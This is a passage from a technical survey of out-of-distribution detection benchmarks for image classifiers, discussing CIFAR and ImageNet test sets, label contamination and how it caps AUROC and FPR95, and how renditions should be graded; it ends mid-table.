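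Some of the remaining errors are faults in the data, which limit the score any detector can reach. Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer and a tractor labelled as a truck among the CIFAR-10 images that their CIFAR-100 detector scored as most familiar. Fox, kangaroo and tractor are all CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector correctly accepted these images. Other cases are ambiguous, because CIFAR-10's automobiles and CIFAR-100's buses both include many vans.

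### Adding a few outliers, or only their names

A team that deploys a detector may be able to collect a few examples of what it should reject. Fort and colleagues call training on such examples few-shot outlier exposure. They keep the fine-tuned transformer fixed and train only a small classifier on its features. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, this classifier has 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class. They repeat the outliers during training to balance the classes.

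The detection score is the total probability of the ID classes. If the classifier gives an image a 60% chance of being a bus, 10% a streetcar and 30% an automobile, the score is 0.70.

AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7% with one image per unknown class, or ten images in all. It reached 99.5% with ten images per class and 99.7% with a hundred. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 beforehand, one image per class gave only 88.7%.

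These results don't show that the detector would catch other kinds of unknown image, since the outliers came from the same ten classes as the test images. Zhang and colleagues forbid such overlap in their benchmark because it turns detection into ordinary supervised classification. The experiment better represents a system whose operators already know what it tends to confuse.

Fort and colleagues also tried using only the names of the unknown classes. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. They used it to compare each image with the class names of both datasets, applied softmax to the match scores, and added up the probabilities of the ID names. They used no CIFAR training images.

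With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC was 69.5% using only the CIFAR-100 names and 94.7% after adding the CIFAR-10 names. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it rose from 89.2% to 94.7%. The two final results must be equal because the probabilities of the two lists add up to one, so swapping their roles only reverses the ranking.

The added names have to describe the actual unknown classes. Replacing them with "the opposite of" followed by each known name lowered AUROC to 61.4% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and 71.9% with CIFAR-10, both below the results for the known names alone.

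Operators who can't name the unknown classes can still adapt CLIP to the known ones. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a method that labels each training image with its best-matching class name and trains a linear layer on those labels. The paper also shows that CLIP features are vulnerable to small pixel changes, which can move an image of a CIFAR-10 deer close to a CIFAR-100 apple in feature space.

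### Has the network already seen the unknown classes?

ImageNet-21k contains labelled pictures of cats, frogs, ships and trucks. A transformer pre-trained on it has learned to recognise these objects before it is fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 as "unknown". Fine-tuning removes the old classes from its possible outputs, but the network may keep the features it used to recognise them. The high scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well the network detects objects it has never seen.

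The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues does not allow auxiliary outliers drawn from the test classes. It also requires classifiers to train only on ID images, but exempts large pre-trained networks. A network can therefore have learned from thousands of labelled trucks in pre-training, although a single truck would be forbidden as an auxiliary outlier.

Fort and colleagues don't discuss the objection, but some of their results are relevant to it. The smaller BiT network was trained on the same ImageNet-21k classes yet scored only 81.7%, so training on the unknown classes isn't enough for a network to detect them.

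A transformer pre-trained without labels and then fine-tuned reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pre-trained with labels and stopped early so that its classification accuracy would be similar. Labels added about four points, but the network without them still beat the earlier record of 85%. This is only a partial answer, because the unlabelled pictures can show the same objects.

Their experiment on bacterial DNA provides better evidence. The classifier learned ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown test classes were all discovered after 2016. The pre-trained transformer reached a Mahalanobis AUROC of 77.5%, up from 64.8% for the earlier model. The pre-training data contained none of the test classes, so the improvement can't come from having seen them. However, the earlier model was a different type of network, so pre-training may not account for all of the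 gain.

Broad pre-training also has a practical defence, since what counts as OOD depends on the classifier's list of classes, not on all the images used to train the network. A user who wants only CIFAR-100 objects accepted has no reason to mind that the network has also learned to recognise frogs. Fort and colleagues compare what a transformer gains from pre-training to the human tester's familiarity with all the objects. Winkens and colleagues similarly note that hospitals have large stores of unlabelled scans but would have to pay experts to remove the unusual ones before training.

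This defence works for everyday objects, which a large pre-training set will usually cover, but it is weaker for a new disease or a new type of vehicle. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k with every CIFAR-10 object removed would show how much of the 96% depends on prior exposure.

### The CIFAR tracks of OpenOOD

OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, standardizes choices previously left to each paper. For CIFAR-10, it sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and tests on the other 9,000. The near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD datasets are handwritten digits (MNIST), SVHN, textures and Places365. The CIFAR-100 track is the same, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group.

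Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlaps with CIFAR. They also set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning detectors. They don't describe cleaning the CIFAR test sets this way, so mislabelled images like the fox probably remain.

TIN-597 is a separate set for methods that train with auxiliary outliers. It contains the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes. This avoids the overlap that made earlier results from such methods hard to interpret.

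The near-OOD score averages two rather different tests, the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's photographs come from a different source than CIFAR's, so they may differ in more than their classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Outlier Exposure averages 88.3% on the near group, compared with 80.3% for softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. If Outlier Exposure scored about 77% on CIFAR-10, slightly above its result in the table from Winkens and colleagues, it would need 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet to reach that average. A high near-OOD average therefore doesn't necessarily mean progress on the CIFAR pair.

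### Recent scores for networks trained from scratch

Recent detectors have brought only small gains for ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR alone. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) makes a slightly altered copy of each image and measures how much the network's strongest activations change. They tend to change more for OOD images. The method then enlarges the features of images that look in-distribution before computing an energy score.

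The table compares it with older methods on OpenOOD's near-OOD groups. None of these methods uses auxiliary outliers. The values are AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Source | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Zhang and colleagues | 88.0 | 80.3 |
| Largest logit | Zhang and colleagues | 87.5 | 81.1 |
| Rotation prediction with labels | Zhang and colleagues | 92.7 | 76.4 |
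| Softmax confidence | Regmi | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| AdaSCALE | Regmi | 90.3 | 81.4 |

AdaSCALE had the best AUROC of the ten methods in Regmi's comparison, but it beat softmax confidence by only about one point. Its FPR95 was almost the same as softmax's with CIFAR-10 as the ID set (43.1% against 43.2%) and worse with CIFAR-100 (57.3% against 55.6%). The 2023 comparison used different networks, so small differences between its results and Regmi's mean little. Rotation prediction from that comparison is still ahead on CIFAR-10, though it is worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-100.

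In 2026, Park and colleagues reported higher figures of up to 92.5% for CIFAR-10 and 82.2% for CIFAR-100. These can't be compared with the scores above because they are averages over the near and far groups, and four of the six OOD sets are far-OOD. On the same average, the nearest-neighbour score from 2022 reaches 92.2% and 81.7%.

### Recent scores for pre-trained networks

Pre-trained networks score much higher, but their best results on this pair are several years old. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Fort and colleagues reached 98.5% in 2021 with a fine-tuned hybrid using class labels, while Barkley and colleagues reached 95.2% in 2026 with DINOv2.

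In the same year, Koner and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer and got almost the same results as Fort and his co-authors. Their detector reached 98.6% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 96.1% with CIFAR-100, where the best other method in their comparison reached 78.3%. They attribute the lead to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. But much of it probably comes from extra data, since their transformer was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and most of the other methods were trained only on CIFAR.

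## Unknown classes close to ImageNet's own

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so almost any photograph is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k cover so many animals and everyday objects that a photograph of something unknown often has a known object in the background. A hard test set needs unknown classes that resemble the known ones, but it gets harder to be sure that an image shows no known class as the resemblance gets closer.

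Most researchers look for unknown classes close to ImageNet-1k's own in ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that includes it. ImageNet-21k's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The same process of web searches and human checks produced both collections, so their images look broadly alike.

### ImageNet-O: images that fooled a ResNet-50

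In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, the first OOD test set made specifically for ImageNet classifiers. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes from the larger ImageNet collection, ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, and kept the images that it assigned to a known class with high confidence. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. Some show a T. rex, which looks much like a triceratops, one of the ImageNet-1k classes.

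Hendrycks and his co-authors used 200 of the known classes as ID and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positive class. With 10,000 validation images from those classes and 2,000 OOD images, random guessing scores 16.7%. The softmax confidence of a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Networks that played no part in the selection also did badly, with a ResNet-152 scoring 18.0% and the vision transformer DeiT-base 24.8%.

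The ResNet-50 did poorly because the selection rule kept only images that such a network had misjudged. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this rule affects the set's difficulty. It reports the best FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved on each of 14 older OOD sets. With a ResNet-50, ImageNet-O was the second hardest of the 14, with an FPR95 of 69.2%. With EVA02-L, a much stronger vision transformer, the FPR95 on ImageNet-O was 18.0%, and seven of the other sets were harder.

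The rule can also concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose 2% of the candidate images really show a known class, and the ResNet-50 is highly confident about 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. Of all the candidates, 1.6% then pass the rule and show a known class, while 4.9% pass and don't. About a quarter of the images that reach the students therefore show a known class, and the students have to find them all by eye.

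### SSB-hard: classes close together in WordNet

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) chose whole classes by their meaning in *Open-Set Recognition*. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) has two ImageNet sets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard, each with 1,000 unknown classes and 50,000 images. For every candidate class in a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, they added up the steps through the WordNet tree to each of the 1,000 known classes. Classes with small totals went into SSB-hard, and classes with large totals went into SSB-easy.

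The choice of unknown classes affects AUROC much more than their number does. With a ResNet-50 and the largest logit as the score, AUROC was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

Total distance is an odd measure of closeness, though. Suppose there are ten known classes. One candidate is 2 steps from one of them and 14 steps from the other nine, for a total of 128. Another is 10 steps from all ten, for a total of 100. The second candidate counts as closer, although a classifier is more likely to confuse the first with the known class 2 steps away. The rule biases SSB-hard towards classes that are moderately close to many known classes. It also favours animals, because ImageNet-1k has so many of them, including more than a hundred dog breeds.

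Nothing in the rule excludes a subtype of a known class, either. SSB includes the rainbow lorikeet, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet-1k class.

### What contamination does to the scores

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) looked for known classes in the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. They inspected 400 random images from each set and counted an image as OOD only if it showed no known object, even in the background. By that standard, 41.6% of SSB-hard and 20.2% of ImageNet-O were ID. Places, a selection of scene photographs, had the highest share, at 59.5%.

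Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, Places includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet-1k class. Other photographs belong to an unknown class but also show an object from a known one, such as a plate beside a table knife or oranges behind a flying fox.

Contamination limits the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 10% of an OOD set shows known classes, and the detector scores those images like any other ID images. It ranks the remaining 90% correctly every time, but ranks the contaminated 10% correctly only half the time, so its AUROC is 90% + 5% = 95%. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of the contaminated images, which gives an FPR95 of 9.5%. For a contaminated share c,

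AUROC = 1 − c/2 and FPR95 = 0.95 c

On SSB-hard, the perfect detector would have an AUROC of 79.2% and an FPR95 of 39.5%, yet Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 92.7% and 33.1% for EVA02-L. The audit's 41.6% comes from 400 images, but sampling error is too small to explain the difference. EVA02-L can beat the perfect detector only by rejecting many images that show known objects. Many of those objects may be small or partly hidden. EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k, so it may have learned to associate these images with other labels.

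A better classifier can therefore get a worse score. Suppose half of an OOD set is contaminated. A weak model accepts 50% of the contaminated images and 40% of the truly unknown ones, so its measured FPR95 is 45%. A stronger model recognises more of the known objects and accepts 90% of the contaminated images, but only 20% of the unknown ones. Its measured FPR95 is 55%, although it makes half as many real mistakes. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognised a roadside pole, which is a known class, and accepted the image. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the image, which counted as correct.

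Bitterwolf and his co-authors released the clean images from eleven of the sets they had inspected, 2,715 in all. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared these samples with the full sets, using EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each set. Averaged over the eleven sets, FPR95 fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the clean samples. The table shows results for eight of the sets, in percent.

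| OOD set | Images showing a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The cleaned results look somewhat too good because they come from choosing the best of 21 detectors on small samples (151 images for SSB-easy). But the improvement is real, since a single detector had an FPR95 of 12.2% on all 2,715 clean images together.

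Contamination had also hidden most of the gap between SSB-hard and SSB-easy. SSB-hard was only 3 points worse on the full sets but nearly 17 points worse on the cleaned samples, so distance in WordNet does predict difficulty, despite its flaws.

Conversely, some ID images show no ImageNet-1k class. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the ID test set in these experiments, and found that 3.8% of the images have this fault. If a perfect detector scores those images as OOD, its AUROC is at most 98.1%. Its FPR95 can still be zero, because the threshold allows it to reject 5% of the ID set.

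### NINCO: every image checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes. They looked at every image themselves, and displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses next to it to help them keep ImageNet's 1,000 classes in mind. They removed any image with a visible object from a known class, and any doubtful case.

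They interpreted the known classes broadly. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan as an unknown class because it fits ImageNet's orangutan class. One of that class's listed names refers only to the Bornean species, but the others cover both. The northern elephant seal qualified as unknown because it is not a sea lion.

NINCO's main bias comes from its choice of classes. Bitterwolf and his co-authors chose varied and challenging classes, and acknowledge that the choice isn't random, since nobody can randomly sample everything that might be photographed. More than half of the classes are species from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. Only one class comes from ImageNet-21k, so a detector may partly be responding to the different source of the photographs. Removing doubtful images probably also made the set a little easier.

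NINCO is organised by class, so it shows which classes a detector gets wrong. The best combination of model and detection method in the original tests was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, which had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. It wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, 91% of the cat-faced spiders, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seal images do contain enough information to recognise the animals, because a transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them correctly.

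How well a score works can depend on the classifier. With a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for softmax confidence. With a ResNet-50, its average was higher than that of softmax confidence, at 85.9% compared with 72.4%.

A detector that does well on NINCO's difficult photographs can still fail on trivial images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple synthetic tests, such as plain black, white or grey images, which a camera fault might produce. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every one of them as ID, while softmax confidence rejected them all.

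### ImageNet-OOD: unambiguous classes from ImageNet-21k

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, wanted clean images from the same source as ImageNet-1k, partly to separate the effect of new classes from that of new styles. Their set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21k. They reached it by removing classes in several steps:

- They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and everything directly above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, a known class.
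- They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. A herbivore can be a cow, for example, but WordNet doesn't place "cattle" below "herbivore".
- They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as part of a known one. If the only known classes are dogs and vehicles, the classifier may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and it is unclear whether a cat should count as unknown.
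- They spent 20 hours looking at sample images to remove classes that people can't reliably tell apart, such as viola and violin, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

These rules avoid most arguments over what counts as unknown, but they remove many of the closest classes. A detector never has to tell an unknown bird from a known one, although animals make up a large part of ImageNet-1k. The set is therefore best suited to testing detectors on new kinds of object.

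Yang and colleagues compared nine scores across 13 networks on ImageNet-OOD and found that the newer scores improved very little over softmax confidence. The rules used to build the dataset may have contributed to this result, but it agrees with the small gains on near-OOD images for CIFAR.

### OpenOOD's near and far groups

In the ImageNet part of the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near-OOD group. The far-OOD group contains the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O.

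They cite the large AUROC gap between the groups as evidence that the two groups "indeed present distinct level of difficulty". This is circular, because they formed the ImageNet groups by how well existing detectors performed. Sorting any list of test sets by score and splitting it in half would produce a similar gap.

The grouping also depends on which detectors were available and how clean the sets are. In later tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 21.2% on Textures, a far set, and 16.9% on NINCO, a near set. On a sample of Textures without contaminated images, the FPR95 was only 9.7%, which reverses the order again.

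Contamination also lowers the highest AUROC a detector can be expected to reach on the near group. By the arithmetic above, a perfect detector would score 79.2% on SSB-hard and close to 100% on NINCO, for an average of about 90%. This limit affects how to interpret the results for ASH, a method that discards most of a network's feature activations before computing a score. With a ResNet-50, replacing softmax confidence with ASH raised AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7% on the far group, but only from 76.0% to 78.2% on the near group. The resemblance between unknown and known classes probably explains much of this difference, but part of it may come from SSB-hard images that the detector is right to accept.

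Other researchers have treated the groups as a measure of how large a distribution shift is. Park and colleagues found that their curvature measure also rises on ImageNet, from ID images to the near group and again to the far group. They note that the ImageNet groups were defined by detection difficulty, but still attribute the trend to increasing shift. On ImageNet, the trend may only mean that curvature separates the same sets that other detectors separate easily. Their CIFAR results are better evidence because the CIFAR groups are based on image content.

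### Fi-ImageNet-1k: mistakes in ImageNet's own validation set

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced a set that avoids the problem of different sources. All its images come from ImageNet-1k's validation set, where they were mislabeled as known classes.

Researchers have known for years that many of these labels are wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent classifiers had improved less than the original labels suggested. Volkov and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the labels are wrong. Estimates vary with the method, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites one of about 20%. Most mislabeled images are unsuitable for an OOD set, because the correct label is often another ImageNet-1k class.

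Rozumnyi and his co-authors therefore started with the 2,597 images that Volkov and colleagues had not assigned to any class. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet-1k class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. For each image, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could choose an ImageNet-1k class or propose another label;
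- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the original photograph and its caption;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ImageNet-1k classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the classes to which earlier annotators had often moved images with the same original label.

In the first stage, two trained annotators independently judged each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call an image OOD, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it. In the second stage, the researchers accepted the verdicts on which the two agreed. In the third, another annotator joined them to review the disputed images, and any image they could not all agree on counted as ambiguous.

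The result was 655 OOD images in 522 classes. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had confidently placed outside ImageNet-1k, 197 contained a known object. So many corrections to careful judgements suggest that a quick check of an OOD set can be unreliable.

Slightly more than half of the images, 358, show a close relative of their original class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The others often resemble their original class more loosely, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. Animals make up 58% of the set.

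The selection rule strongly biases the set towards images that look like a particular known class, because each image had already passed a human check for that class. It also leaves out unknown objects that the annotators couldn't name. The set has barely more than one image per class, so unlike NINCO, it can't show which classes a detector handles badly.

### Scores on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers, using the remaining 48,365 unambiguous validation images as ID. The best combination of detector and classifier wrongly accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. It used a variant of the Mahalanobis score with DINOv3-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter network that learned its features from unlabelled images. The variant scales feature vectors to length one and subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. Adding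 22 more classifiers did not improve the result.

The table gives the best FPR95 of the 21 detectors for each classifier and OOD set, in percent.

| OOD set | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 69.2 | 30.6 | 18.0 |
| SSB-hard | 73.1 | 51.4 | 33.1 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

EVA02-L's FPR95 averaged 21.2% over the 14 older sets but was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The hardest older set for the model was 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet-21k classes, where its FPR95 was 48.2%, and 32% of that set's images are contaminated. EVA02-L's AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 84.2%, about the same as on the random classes. Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore harder than the random classes mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

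EVA02-L beats DINOv3-7B by 12 to 20 points on ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, but by only about one point on NINCO and not at all on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The first three sets all come from ImageNet-21k, whose labels EVA02-L learned in pre-training. This fits the objection that a pre-trained network has already seen the "unknown" classes, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k, 655 images, can't explain the high error. If a detector accepts a share p of all such images, the standard error of an estimate of p from n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 655, that is 1.9 percentage points. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each older set, and the samples' average FPR95 was within 0.13 points of the full set's. But 655 images are too few to rank the best detectors, which often differ by only a point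 or two.

### Naming the unknown classes

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP, without training them on ImageNet-1k. When the models were given only the 1,000 known class names, their best FPR95 was 71.8%, worse than for most of the supervised classifiers.

Adding names of things outside the known classes helped, as it had in the CIFAR experiments with CLIP. NegLabel uses the same kind of score as Fort and colleagues, the total softmax probability of the known names. It divides the similarities by 0.01 before the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to the known name "weasel" and 0.32 to "tayra", and the other names contribute almost nothing to the softmax. If "tayra" is among the added names, the score is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If it is missing, the score is close to 1 and the detector accepts the image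 as a known class.

The results depend heavily on which names the researchers added. The table gives FPR95 in percent, both as an average over the eight models and for SigLIP2-g alone, the model with the best results.

| Added names | Average | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike any known class | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| 500 unknown categories from a language model, with a different score | 70.2 | 64.6 |
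| 20 lookalikes for each known class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| Lookalikes and WordNet entries together | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| The true labels of the OOD images | 13.8 | 6.0 |

The WordNet entries help little because NegLabel selects them for being far from the known classes, so they are unlikely to include a tayra. Asking GPT-5.4 for lookalikes produces such names directly. The best result without the true labels is 51.2%, so every deployable detector still accepts more than half of the images.

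The lookalike results may be slightly optimistic. The researchers chose 20 names per class after testing different numbers on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. GPT-5.4 also described the images for the annotators, so its lookalike names may tend to match the wording of the final labels.

Close lookalikes are less useful when the unknown classes are further away. On NINCO, the average FPR95 was 50.4% with the lookalikes, 44.9% with the WordNet entries and 40.7% with both. All three are much worse than EVA02-L's 16.9%.

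The 6.0% with the true labels shows that SigLIP2-g's features can separate most of the images when the model has the right words. This result doesn't test whether a detector could find those words, because the researchers gave the model the exact list of test classes.

### Are images that people mislabelled a fair test?

ImageNet's original labellers accepted all 655 images as known classes, while EVA02-L with its best detector rejected about a third of them. The annotators who corrected the labels had search engines, a language model and time to discuss disputed cases. Nobody has measured how well people do with only the image and the class list, so despite the detectors' high error rates, it's unclear whether they are worse than people at this task.

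A more serious objection is that ImageNet's training images may have the same fault, since they went through much the same labelling process as the validation images. If 1.3% of them do, as in the validation set, about 16,000 training images show unknown classes under known labels. A classifier may have been trained on several tayras labelled as weasels. For that classifier, tayras are not entirely outside the training distribution, and accepting one is consistent with its training labels. Testing this would require training a classifier on cleaned labels, which Rozumnyi and colleagues don't do.

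Faulty training labels can't be the whole explanation, however. The vision-language models never trained on ImageNet's labels, yet without added names they accepted at least 71.8% of the images. The difficulty also extends beyond fine distinctions between related species or machines. With softmax confidence over the known names, the same models accepted an average of 83.1% of the images that show a close relative of a known class, and 75.6% of the others.

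Some of those other cases are debatable. One image shows a hexagonal pattern that the original labellers called a honeycomb, and a person could reasonably agree or disagree. Volkov and colleagues also revised some class definitions, and a narrower definition turns borderline images into OOD images, even though the classifier learned from the older, broader labels. Agreement among three annotators reduces such disputes but can't remove them, since all three used the same definitions and evidence.

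Fi-ImageNet-1k is a fair test for a user who needs exact class boundaries, such as an ecologist counting weasels in a region that also has tayras. It gives a poor estimate of how often a detector will fail on unknown images in general, because it consists entirely of images that had already misled someone. NINCO is the best of these five sets for estimating that rate, if its classes resemble those the user expects to meet.

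## Drawings and sculptures of known classes in ImageNet-Renditions

ImageNet-Renditions contains known classes in unfamiliar styles, such as a cartoon lighthouse or an embroidered strawberry, whereas the ImageNet test sets described so far contain ordinary-looking photographs of new classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure how well classifiers name such images. Many papers call it ImageNet-R, a name also used for the resized images from the ODIN release. Other researchers later used it to test detectors, and they still disagree about whether a detector should accept its images.

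### How Hendrycks and colleagues built the set

ImageNet has few renditions because its creators told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." To find renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on the photo-sharing site Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "sculpture". For a query like "lighthouse cartoon", workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the images that showed a lighthouse. Graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one label. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset, ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not independent.

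ImageNet-Renditions has 30,000 images covering 200 of ImageNet-1k's classes. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose classes that people often draw or model, such as strawberries rather than radiators. They didn't use all 1,000 classes, partly because annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. Using 200 fairly distinct classes also makes it clearer when a classifier is wrong.

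People recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, but classifiers do not. A ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-Renditions and 63.9% of the renditions. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k lowered the error on renditions only to 62.8%. Two ways of distorting the training images helped more. AugMix applies random chains of simple image operations, and DeepAugment passes each image through an image-processing network while randomly altering the network's internal computations. Together they lowered the error to 53.2%, which supports the view that classifiers rely too much on natural texture.

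ImageNet-Renditions is an awkward set for a detector because every image shows a known class, yet the ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly two in three of them.

### What should a detector do with a cartoon dog?

One approach is to flag drawings of known classes as OOD, as *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) does with cartoons and sketches. It also counts unknown classes as OOD, and its detector estimates only whether an image comes from the training distribution.

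The best argument for flagging is that accuracy on photographs is no evidence of accuracy on drawings. Hsu and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities implicitly assume that the image is in-distribution:

p(class | ID, image) = p(class and ID | image) / p(ID | image)

If an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution, and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog, the classifier reports 90% confidence in "dog". The user also needs to know the 10% chance that the image is in-distribution.

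Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, take a similar position for practical reasons. Operators of deployed systems usually have no correct labels, so Dadalto and colleagues want a detector to flag any shift that might reduce accuracy, such as drawings shown to a model trained on natural pictures. They add that some shifts, such as mild image corruption, are harmless, and that practitioners should distinguish these from the harmful ones.

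Full-spectrum detection requires the detector to accept a cartoon dog because "dog" is a known class. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call the cartoon something new. They add that systems usually withhold predictions on flagged images, so flagging the cartoon wastes any ability the classifier has to handle new styles. This matters most when the shift is routine. For example, if a detector flags every chest X-ray from a second hospital because that hospital's machine produces slightly different images, the classifier is useless there.

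Under failure detection, the detector should accept a cartoon of a known class only if the classifier labels it correctly. It should also reject ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whether the image was unusual or ordinary. Images of unknown classes always count as failures, because none of the available labels is right.

The drawback of failure detection is that the correct decision depends on the classifier. If a team replaces its ResNet-50 with a model that recognises more drawings, the detector should accept some images that it previously should have rejected. This makes it difficult to compare detectors across classifiers.

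### One set of scores, three grades

The same scores can get very different grades under these definitions. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and its detector scores six images as follows.

| Image | Score | Flag any shift | Full-spectrum | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, right label | 0.95 | accept | accept | accept |
| Cat photo, right label | 0.90 | accept | accept | accept |
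| Leopard photo | 0.60 | reject | reject | reject |
| Cartoon dog, right label | 0.50 | reject | accept | accept |
| Fox photo | 0.40 | reject | reject | reject |
| Cartoon cat, wrong label | 0.30 | reject | accept | reject |

If the detector should flag any shift, its AUROC is 100%, because both ordinary photographs score higher than every other image. Under full-spectrum detection, the image to accept scores higher than the image to reject in only five of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 62.5%. Under failure detection, it scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%.

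Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured the same effect with real detectors. They took the unknown classes from ImageNet-OOD and averaged the results over their 13 networks. The table gives AUROC in percent. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and ReAct caps unusually high feature activations.

| Score | ID photographs, accept all | Renditions, accept all | Renditions, accept only if classified correctly |
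|---|---|---|---|
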